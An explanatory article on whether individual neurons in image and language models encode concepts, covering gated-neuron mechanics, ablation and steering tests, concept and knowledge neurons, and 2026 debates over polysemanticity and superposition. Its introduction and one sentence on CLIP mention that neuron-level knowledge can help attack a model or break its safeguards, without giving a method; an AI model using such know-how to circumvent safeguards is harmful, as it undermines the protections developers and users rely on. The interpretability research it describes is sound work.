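# Single neurons in AI models: whether they encode concepts, and whether they can be used to steer or attack a model

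## Neurons, and how researchers look for a concept in one

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned during training, and passes on a single number, its activation. Researchers say a neuron "fires" when its activation is large.

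Some neurons fire on things a person easily recognises, such as one particular celebrity or text in German. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, began with neurons for that reason. Much of the field later moved to other units, but several papers from 2026 have reopened the question of whether neurons are useful units to study. Someone who knows what a neuron stands for might be able to tell what a model is processing or change what it does, which is as useful for breaking a model's safeguards as for maintaining them.

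### From image networks to language models

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, for which the weighted sum is about 0.67. The nonlinear function in this example is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron's activation is also about 0.67.

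In convolutional networks that process images, a neuron is usually a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the picture and produces a map of activations. The activations are high wherever the filter's pattern appears. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. In a network that classifies scenes, some filters in the later layers fire consistently on aeroplanes or fur.

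Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it twice. First an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as the running sum of the blocks' outputs so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next.

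A neuron in a language model is one hidden unit inside an MLP block, and its activation is its value after the nonlinearity. Some earlier work instead measured the coordinates of the block's output. No nonlinearity acts on those coordinates individually, so there is less reason to expect any one of them to correspond to a concept.

Current models mostly use gated neurons. The commonest design is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral according to *Prox* (2026). Each gated neuron has three weight vectors: a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w. If x is the residual stream as it enters the block, after a rescaling step, the activation is

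h = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds h times w to the residual stream. The dot product g·x is large and positive when x points the same way as g, and negative when x points the opposite way. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^−z), which stays close to z when z is large and positive, approaches zero when z is very negative, and dips slightly below zero in between. The output vector w is the same for every input. Only h varies, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

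Suppose that g·x = 3 and u·x = −2. SiLU(3) is about 2.86, so h is about −5.7 and the neuron adds −5.7w. If w on its own would raise the score of the token "Paris", the neuron here lowers it. The signs of the two dot products can combine in four ways:

| g·x | u·x | h | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | about 5.7 | adds w strongly |
| 3 | −2 | about −5.7 | subtracts w strongly |
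| −1 | 2 | about −0.54 | subtracts w weakly |
| −1 | −2 | about 0.54 | adds w weakly |

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, uses the word pole for each sign of a neuron's activation, and the two poles of one neuron can mean different things. A label such as L23/N8079− therefore gives the layer, the neuron and the pole. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" in two unrelated settings: when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the vector that promotes "John" is −w. A researcher who looked only at large positive activations would miss it.

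Even sorting activations by pole can be too coarse, because h is positive whether the gate and input are both positive or both negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector corresponds closely to the word "again". The link with "again" showed up only when the gate and input were both negative, about 17% of the time. When both were positive, the paper found no obvious pattern. In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the input negative, and the strongest of these activations tended to come before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

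Researchers can study what a neuron writes to the residual stream without running the model. They multiply the neuron's output vector, w, by the matrix that converts the residual stream into token scores. The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest results and suppresses those with the lowest (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*). When the neuron's activation is negative, the promoted and suppressed tokens swap. What a neuron writes need not match what activates it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. Neurons in the early-middle layers tended to add more of the direction they had detected, while those in later layers tended to remove it.

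### Four claims in one label

A researcher who labels a neuron in a language model "French text" may be making any of four claims. People discussing neurons often don't distinguish these claims, but each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The neuron fires on French | Read the inputs that activate it most |
| It fires on nothing else | Measure selectivity on all inputs, or on a random sample |
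| The model uses it to handle French | Remove or replace its activation and see what the model loses |
| Changing it changes behaviour predictably | Steer: set the activation higher or lower and read the output |

For the first test, the researcher runs the model over a large body of text and reads the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. Gerstner and Schütze used about 20 million tokens and kept the sixteen strongest examples for each sign combination. If every top passage for the invented neuron is in French, the neuron passes, at least on this body of text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, where neurons that looked interpretable from their top examples in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another. Testing on newly written text gives some protection against this. Avrahamy and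 colleagues had a language model write 40 passages that fit a description and 40 that did not, then compared the neuron's peak activations on the two sets.

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly are a small part of what it responds to. Suppose a sample holds a million tokens, 10,000 of them French, and the neuron fires on 9,000 of the French tokens but also, less strongly, on 30,000 others in Catalan or legal Latin. It fires on 90% of the French tokens, but fewer than a quarter of the tokens it fires on are French. Researchers disagree about whether the weaker firings should count against it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

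The top passages also leave out any French text on which the neuron is inactive. Looking only at highly activating inputs measures what *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* calls recall, the share of the neuron's strong activations that a description covers, so the description "text" would score perfectly. The F1-score, which passed that paper's sanity checks, also penalizes a description for inputs that fit it but don't activate the neuron.

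A sparse probe automates the search for candidate neurons. It is a small classifier that tries to tell French from other text, for example, by reading only one or a few neurons. Success shows only that the information can be read from those neurons. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) ran diagnostic checks on neurons that a sparse probe had picked out as predicting hallucination, the tendency of a model to make things up. Intervening on these neurons had a larger effect than intervening on random ones from the same layer, but the probe's choice of neurons was not unique. Cavus and colleagues ask researchers to separate the claim that certain neurons predict something (detection) from the claim that it is located in them (localization).

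Testing the third claim requires an intervention. In ablation, the researcher sets the neuron to zero or to its average value and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. In patching, the researcher replaces the activation with one recorded on a different input. If ablating the French neuron leaves the model's predictions on French text as good as before, the neuron fails the third test even though it passed the first. This can easily happen, because many other neurons may carry the same signal, or later layers may make little use of whatever w adds.

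*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) found something similar when it tested several neurons that respond to German text in a small Pythia model. Setting one of them, L3N669, to its average value raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on German by more than 10%. Ablating most of the others made little difference. Feucht and Bau report that removing a single "snow" unit from the scene classifier cut its accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%.

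Ablation can overstate or understate a neuron's role. If a neuron's usual value is far from zero, setting it to zero pushes the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting damage may have little to do with the neuron's job. If another unit can take over, the damage understates the neuron's role. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zeroing a group of neurons and resampling them (filling in their values from other inputs) gave completely opposite results. A neuron may therefore still have a role even if one ablation suggests it has none.

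Controls help rule out some false findings. In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and by the standard statistics of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond to social emotion. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that interpretability has the same problem, because probes and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. A good ablation therefore includes a comparison group. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), removing neurons in GPT-2 that respond to one sense of an ambiguous word, such as the financial sense of "bank", lowered the model's accuracy at telling senses apart by 8 percentage points from 73%. Removing neurons that respond to both senses alike lowered accuracy by less than one point.

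Steering tests the fourth claim. Arora and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by a chosen number. Zero removes the activation, two doubles it, and a negative number reverses its effect. Multiplication does little when the activation is near zero, so to get French from a model that is reading English, a researcher would have to set the activation to a fixed high value instead. The researcher should predict a specific result beforehand, such as a correct answer in French, because a large enough change to many neurons will alter the output somehow, even if it only makes the output unusable.

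Ablation and steering can also give different results. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that removing about 400 neurons from one layer usually didn't change the error rate. Shifting the values of a relatively small number of neurons produced more errors, and these were closer to the kind the experimenters expected. The effect of steering also depends on context. Feucht and Bau describe an image generator that drew extra doors when researchers switched on its "door" neurons, but only where a door made sense and not, for example, in the sky.

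### Other units, and who can look inside

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that look unrelated. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Tigges and colleagues stress that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on how broadly one defines a concept. For example, a neuron that responds to French and Catalan can be described as having two meanings or just one, "Romance languages".

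A direction is a weighted combination of neurons or coordinates that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight is on one coordinate. Directions matter most to researchers who accept superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate a model's activations by combining a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. The approximation always leaves out some of the original activation.

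A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for one behaviour. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced a circuit in which some neurons represented Texas and others represented the step of naming a capital.

Open-weight models, such as Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, have parameters that anyone can download, inspect and change. A person who runs one on their own hardware can record every activation and overwrite any of them, so they can run all four tests without the developer's permission. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website, saves people some of this work by hosting learned features for models such as Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.

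A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and ordinary users see only the text it returns. Only the developer and people it gives access to can see the activations. Anthropic's customers could not have run its 2024 experiment on the closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model started talking about the bridge (Anthropic, 2024). Outsiders who want to check a finding about a closed model usually have to test it on a different model. For example, when commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) appeared on a later Anthropic report about Claude, another commentary published alongside them replicated some of the report's findings on an open-weight model. Nearly all the public evidence on single neurons also comes from open-weight models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters,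 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the newest neuron methods work on laboratories' unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some of them will.

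## The case that single neurons carry concepts

Some researchers think that a network's own neurons are the right units for understanding it. In the strongest version of this view, most neurons respond to something a person can name, and the apparent exceptions come mostly from weak tools and flawed network designs. If so, researchers could study a network directly instead of training a second network to interpret it. A 2020 article, *curve detectors*, argued that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits, researchers would have a path to reverse engineering a whole network. The article also said that not every neuron was meaningful, and much of the field came to agree. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

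### Early concept neurons

The idea has a parallel in neuroscience. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single brain cells in epilepsy patients, who had electrodes implanted for medical reasons, while the patients looked at pictures. One cell in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fired for photographs of the actor Halle Berry, including in costume as Catwoman, and also for drawings of her and for her written name. It did not fire for other famous actors. These "concept cells" remain contentious, and Feucht and Bau note that Gabriel Kreiman, who worked on the study, now doubts this line of work. Researchers can test an artificial neuron on millions of inputs, but a patient can look at only a limited number of pictures, so the researchers could not rule out that the cell also fired for something they never showed.

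In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues at Google and Stanford trained a large network on 10 million unlabeled still images from YouTube videos. They searched the network for a neuron whose activation separated cat faces from other pictures. The best one classified about 75% of the test images correctly, and the best neuron for human faces about 82%. Answering "no cat" every time would have scored about 65%, so the cat neuron was a fairly weak detector. The result drew attention because the neuron had developed without any labels identifying cats.

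The "sentiment neuron" of 2017 performed much better. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, then used its 4,096 units to classify film reviews as positive or negative. All the units together reached an accuracy of 92.9%, and a single unit reached 92.3%. When the researchers held that unit at a high or low value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews to match. This was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time, and the unit was part of its running memory, so it is not quite the same as an MLP neuron in a transformer.

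Each study looked for one concept and reported the best neuron for it. In 2017, David Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which instead checks every neuron in a layer against a long list of concepts. The method marks where a filter is most active in each image and where a concept such as snow appears, then measures the overlap. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a filter's active region covers 100 pixels, the snow covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector if its score passed 0.04, a threshold so lenient that a "snow detector" could miss much of the snow.

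In the 2017 study, Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than other directions do. They replaced a layer's filters with random mixtures of the same filters. This is a rotation, so the layer still held exactly the same information, but far fewer of the mixtures matched a concept. If concepts lay in arbitrary directions, the original filters should have had no advantage.

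Later work linked these labels to the network's behavior. Feucht and Bau report that in a scene classifier, filters with clearer interpretations mattered more to the classification. In a network that generated pictures of churches, switching off 20 filters that matched trees removed more than half of the tree pixels.

In 2021 Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported multimodal neurons, which respond to one concept in several forms. They found them in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. They identified these neurons by collecting the images that activated each neuron most and by using feature visualization, in which an algorithm starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Feature visualization can reveal what a neuron responds to without depending on a particular set of photographs. Their best-known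 example is a Spider-Man neuron in the last layer of one version of CLIP's image network. It fired on photographs of spiders, drawings of the character and pictures of the written word "spider". This response to written words also gives attackers a way to fool the model.

The team studied a neuron for Donald Trump more closely, hand-labelling about 650 images chosen to cover a range of activations. Pictures of Trump produced the strongest activations, while weaker ones included pictures of associates such as Mike Pence. This pattern, with a clear concept at the strongest activations and related material at weaker ones, recurs in the 2026 work. Feucht stresses that CLIP has to represent high-level meanings to match pictures with captions, but still finds it surprising that single neurons capture some of them. Feucht has a reservation about comparing these neurons with the Halle Berry cell.

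Language models have such neurons too. Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for them in 2023 using sparse probes. According to Feucht and Bau, Gurnee's team found single neurons in the middle layers for broad contexts such as "this is Python code". Many neurons in the early layers fired on several unrelated phrases. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The method was to work out how a group of attention heads summarises the surrounding text, then determine which neurons that summary would affect.

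### Knowledge neurons and their critics

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues made the most ambitious early claim about language models, that a few neurons hold a particular fact. They gave the model BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its usual value and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. They kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings of the same fact, about four per fact on average, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by about 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about 31%. Neurons chosen only for being highly active had much less effect.

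A drop of 29% leaves most of the probability in place. If BERT gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, the drop would lower that to about 0.43, and "Dublin" might well still be the top answer. The neurons clearly help the model complete the sentence, but the experiment doesn't show that they store the fact.

In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues applied the same approach to grammar, such as whether "this" or "these" goes with a noun, and found neurons for that as well. They also found that editing a fact in a model was unlike changing a belief, because the model often failed to give the matching answer when they reversed the relation or used a synonym. They concluded that the neurons carry patterns of expression, which may involve both grammar and meaning, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification.

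Researchers who argue today that single neurons represent concepts don't need to claim that a single neuron stores a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap, for example, find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A neuron can represent "Ireland" or "capital cities" without storing the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

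### Cammarata's rereading of the classic cases

The case against neurons rested on a few famous examples in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and on poor results in language models. Nick Cammarata helped produce both. He and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, and he later started a project at OpenAI to have a language model explain neurons. In the project's 2023 results, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure. In a study of a small one-layer language model that same year, Anthropic gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 on its rubric, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

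In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, published an essay arguing that he and most of the field had misread the evidence. He describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's first example is a neuron that fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, ordinary feature visualization tends to exaggerate because the algorithm looks for whatever raises the activation most. The training set contains many cats and dogs, so it adds whiskers and fur that have little to do with the neuron. Cammarata's team adjusted the algorithm so that its images activate the network more as real photographs do. They also looked at what makes the neuron's activation most negative.

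On this evidence, the neuron responds to V shapes. Pointed fox faces activate it, as do jets of flame, the fronts of some cars and the spray from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels have the opposite effect. These negative examples matter because a determined observer could probably find something in common between any two pictures, so a label as broad as "V shape" is easy to find after the fact. With the contrast between pointed and round things, other researchers can predict how the neuron will respond to new pictures and test the prediction.

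The second famous case is the circuit behind the idea of superposition. An InceptionV1 neuron that detects cars passes its signal to a set of neurons in the next layer that seemed to respond to dogs. Cammarata and Olah inferred that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which later layers could read to recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this. According to 高, the team traced the circuit forward and removed parts of it, and concluded that the so-called dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look symmetrical. Both dogs and cars seen from the front fit that description. The signal then continues separately into the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

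Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he and Olah ever showed, and that he knows of no second one in the published literature. If he is right, the influential superposition hypothesis had less direct support from real networks than many people assumed. That would not refute the hypothesis, since a network could overlap its features in other ways, but it would remove the example that introduced many researchers to the idea.

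### A cleaner InceptionV1

Cammarata also investigated why the late layers of InceptionV1 had seemed so hard to interpret. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer. He blames faults in the network's architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made them look worse. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In this version, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easily interpretable.

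This is a good test because the network's size stayed fixed. Superposition is thought to happen because a network has too few neurons for everything it needs to represent. The improved network had no more neurons than before and just as many things to recognise, so a shortage of neurons cannot explain why the original's neurons represented concepts less cleanly.

Cammarata then trained versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks are less specific. One neuron in a small network may cover many kinds of car, while a larger network has separate neurons for particular kinds. If small networks made up for a shortage of neurons by combining unrelated things, their neurons should look more arbitrary instead. Gurnee and colleagues had suggested that neurons for text might also be less specific in smaller models, with one neuron for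 capital letters in a small model and separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet in a large one.

These results come from image classifiers, and whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" is partly subjective. Cammarata has put the network online, so others can examine the neurons and judge for themselves.

### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in the new networks, and many in language models, still respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these to a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one thing, then extends to something closely related, and then extends again. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last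 steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

高 gives the visual example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then also to other yellow things, round things, and animals that appear in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but the flowers and the broccoli look like an odd pair to someone who doesn't know the steps between them.

Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one neuron to respond to several things. They differ in what a researcher should expect to find on a closer look:

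| Question | Superposition | Recursive generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Why do two things share a neuron? | They rarely interfere with each other | One grew out of the other, or both grew from a common start |
| What does the grouping tell a researcher? | Almost nothing, since many other groupings would have worked as well | How the network relates the two things |
| What happens in a smaller network? | Neurons combine more unrelated things | Neurons cover broader concepts |
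| What should training show? | No particular order | New uses branching off from older ones |

The last row is the most useful for telling the two apart, because a researcher can save copies of a network during training and watch a neuron's uses appear. Cammarata says he has done this and the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 in its original, messy form and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret, and these too seemed to be taking on reasonable, related uses.

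The idea may explain too much, because with enough intermediate steps someone can connect nearly any two concepts. A convincing case therefore needs evidence that the steps happened in order during training, as with "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself", not just a plausible chain that someone thought of later.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's most quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have a single main job, though they may also have minor related uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand about 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

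The 90% figure is a share of poles rather than neurons. A neuron whose positive activations stand for one thing and whose negative activations stand for another counts as two poles with one job each, although many earlier studies would have called it polysemantic. If a neuron's two poles were independent and each had a 90% chance of having one main job, both would pass in only 81% of neurons, and even those neurons could stand for two different things. Counting by pole is reasonable because a neuron can only take one sign at a time, but it makes the figure hard to compare with older ones. The 1.7% from 2023 also came from a different model and a different kind of test, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% combines the effects of better models, better tools and a changed definition.

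Cammarata cautions that the share of neurons with one job depends on how broadly a researcher understands "one thing", where they set the threshold for weak activations, and whether that threshold is a percentile or a fraction of the neuron's highest activation. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Counting those responses would give it more jobs, though related ones. In the sets he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small.

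Errors in the tools can also make neurons seem less specific than they are. The audit listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron, but often these were cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed the connection because it analyzed only the text before the neuron fired. Cammarata does not think a single score is important, and says he kept a rough number because early readers felt lost without one.

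*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review in which the researcher said that some people had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of several sceptics, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the big picture.

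Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are readable, because interpretability is its business. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, describes the company's work on techniques to understand, audit and edit neural networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. But the essay argues that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders, which the Sequoia interview presented as Goodfire's breakthrough on superposition.

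### Grouping a neuron's uses by circuit

Counting the topics that activate a neuron may be the wrong approach if "one thing" is so hard to define. In a November 2026 companion paper, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire and including Cammarata, proposed counting what the neuron does in the network instead. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, so only some of its MLP units run on each token.

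The researchers trace which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation in a given context, and how its output affected later neurons. This gives a small subcircuit for each context. They then cluster the subcircuits so that uses of the neuron with similar causes and effects end up in the same group, which they call a mode.

A neuron might fire on both cake recipes and chemistry instructions. If in both cases the same earlier neurons, for quantities and units, activate it, and it affects the same later neurons, which predict the next step of a procedure, then it has one mode. A person might describe that mode as "instructions with measured amounts", although a researcher who sorts by topic would say the neuron has two meanings. If the chemistry text activated the neuron through entirely different neurons and affected different ones afterwards, it would have two modes.

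Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. When a neuron had several modes that mattered, they were few and the researchers could tell them apart. An appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue only that a short description can cover a neuron's important firings. They also tested such descriptions by having a judge model use them to predict when neurons fire, and the results separately support this claim.

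Modes make the question more precise, because researchers who disagree about whether recipes and chemistry are "related" can look at the same circuits. Someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to fall into one cluster. The emphasis on causal effect also plays down rare modes, which seems right for explaining a model's typical behaviour. But an auditor looking for something a model does once in a million prompts might care more about a rare mode, such as tornadoes, than a common one, such as Colorado.

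The approach also fits earlier evidence that circuits can be traced through neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features, which researchers had often preferred because they were thought to be sparser.

### Reading what a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, published further evidence later in November 2026. Like the Goodfire group, they study more than the text that makes a neuron fire. They focus on what the neuron adds to the model's computation.

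To read this, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced as a way to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The simpler method, multiplying the output vector w by the token-score matrix U, treats w as if it reached the end of the model unchanged. In reality, every later layer reads the residual stream and may react to what the neuron added. The J-lens estimates that reaction. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output of a system changes when someone makes a small change to each input. Here the inputs are the coordinates of the residual stream at one layer, and the outputs are its coordinates at the end of the model. Averaging this matrix over many positions in many texts gives a matrix J for each layer. Ignoring a final rescaling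 step, a neuron with activation h then changes the token scores by about

h × U J w

Leaving out J gives the simpler method. J is an average, so it can be wrong about a particular prompt. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and built a version that mostly discards them.

The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (number 2760 in layer 28) activates on text about password cracking and on text about the Gospels. These topics have nothing obvious in common, so the neuron looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron when judged by its inputs. But its output has the same effect in both contexts, making "John" more likely as the next word. Shone and Dunlap point out that the existing automated description of the neuron, which another group generated from the text that activates it, does not mention John. That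 description might be accurate about some of the neuron's inputs, but it would not help someone trying to work out why the model answered "John".

This example is favourable because layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, where neurons often directly affect the next word, and because a name is easy to recognise in a list of tokens. A neuron in an early layer may contribute something that no single word describes, such as "the second item in a list", and the J-lens can only output tokens.

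The "John" neuron also suggests a stricter test of mixed concepts, namely whether a neuron adds two unrelated concepts, say "John" and "purple", in a single firing. Nobody could tell from such a neuron alone which concept the model was using, and anyone who amplified it to get one would also get the other. A neuron that fires on two unrelated inputs avoids this problem if it adds the same concept each time. A neuron that has one meaning when its activation is positive and another when it is negative is also manageable, because the sign shows which meaning applies. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

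Cammarata's 90% comes from counting the jobs a pole has across everything that activates it, while the 1% concerns what a neuron adds at one moment. A neuron could fail his test and still pass the other, as the "John" neuron might. The two results support each other only loosely, but together they suggest that some of the apparent disorder in neurons comes from looking only at their inputs.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this by moving the output to other layers and checking whether it still had the same effect. Several earlier studies had suggested that representations change from layer to layer. In that case, a vector that means "Paris" in layer 10 might mean something else, or nothing, in layer 20, and a researcher would need a separate dictionary for every layer.

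This helps researchers follow a computation through a model. If one neuron adds "Paris" early on and another removes it ten layers later, a researcher can compare their output vectors to see that both act on the same concept. It also helps explain how a later layer can use what an earlier one wrote, since the residual stream carries everything in the same coordinates. But the match is approximate and holds only across most layers, so researchers still need to check a comparison between two distant neurons by experiment.

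## The case that concepts are spread across many neurons

The opposing view is that a network usually represents a concept as a pattern of activation across many neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many such patterns. If that is right, labelling neurons one at a time would produce clear labels for a few of them but miss most of the meaning, which is in the combinations. Researchers who hold this view accept that the Spider-Man neuron exists, but they doubt that most neurons are like it or that a network needs them to be. They also give a mathematical reason why a network might do better to spread its concepts across many neurons.

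### Random directions

By 2013, researchers commonly interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied this method to both single units and random directions. For a random direction, they ranked images by a randomly weighted sum of the activations of all the units in the layer.

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in a layer's whole space of activations, and that individual units have no special status. They compared single units with random directions, which are random weighted combinations of a layer's units. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a rounded lower stroke, and the digits that scored highest along one random direction had a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the photographs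 that scored highest along random directions also seemed to belong together.

They judged the images by eye and gave no scores. Bau and colleagues responded directly with a rotation experiment. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) takes the claim about random directions as its default hypothesis. The team found fewer matches after rotating AlexNet's units, which is evidence against the claim.

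A later study of the language model BERT suggests why random directions looked meaningful. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated a unit they called neuron 221. In a set of questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they were mostly about events on a particular date, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

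Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that scored highest on a neuron, those that scored highest on a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets chosen at random. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

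Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours. These sentences can share a pattern even if the direction doesn't represent it. Each dataset also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the same direction leads to a different pattern in each one.

This is a serious warning about top examples, for neurons and directions equally. It is weaker evidence against neurons themselves, because the "neurons" in the study were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not units inside an MLP block. There was little reason to expect those coordinates to do better than random directions.

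### Selective neurons that the network can do without

A neuron might respond cleanly to one thing and still contribute little to what the network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit was for one class of image and then how much the network suffered without it. Their selectivity index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

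where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 6/10, or 0.6. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1.

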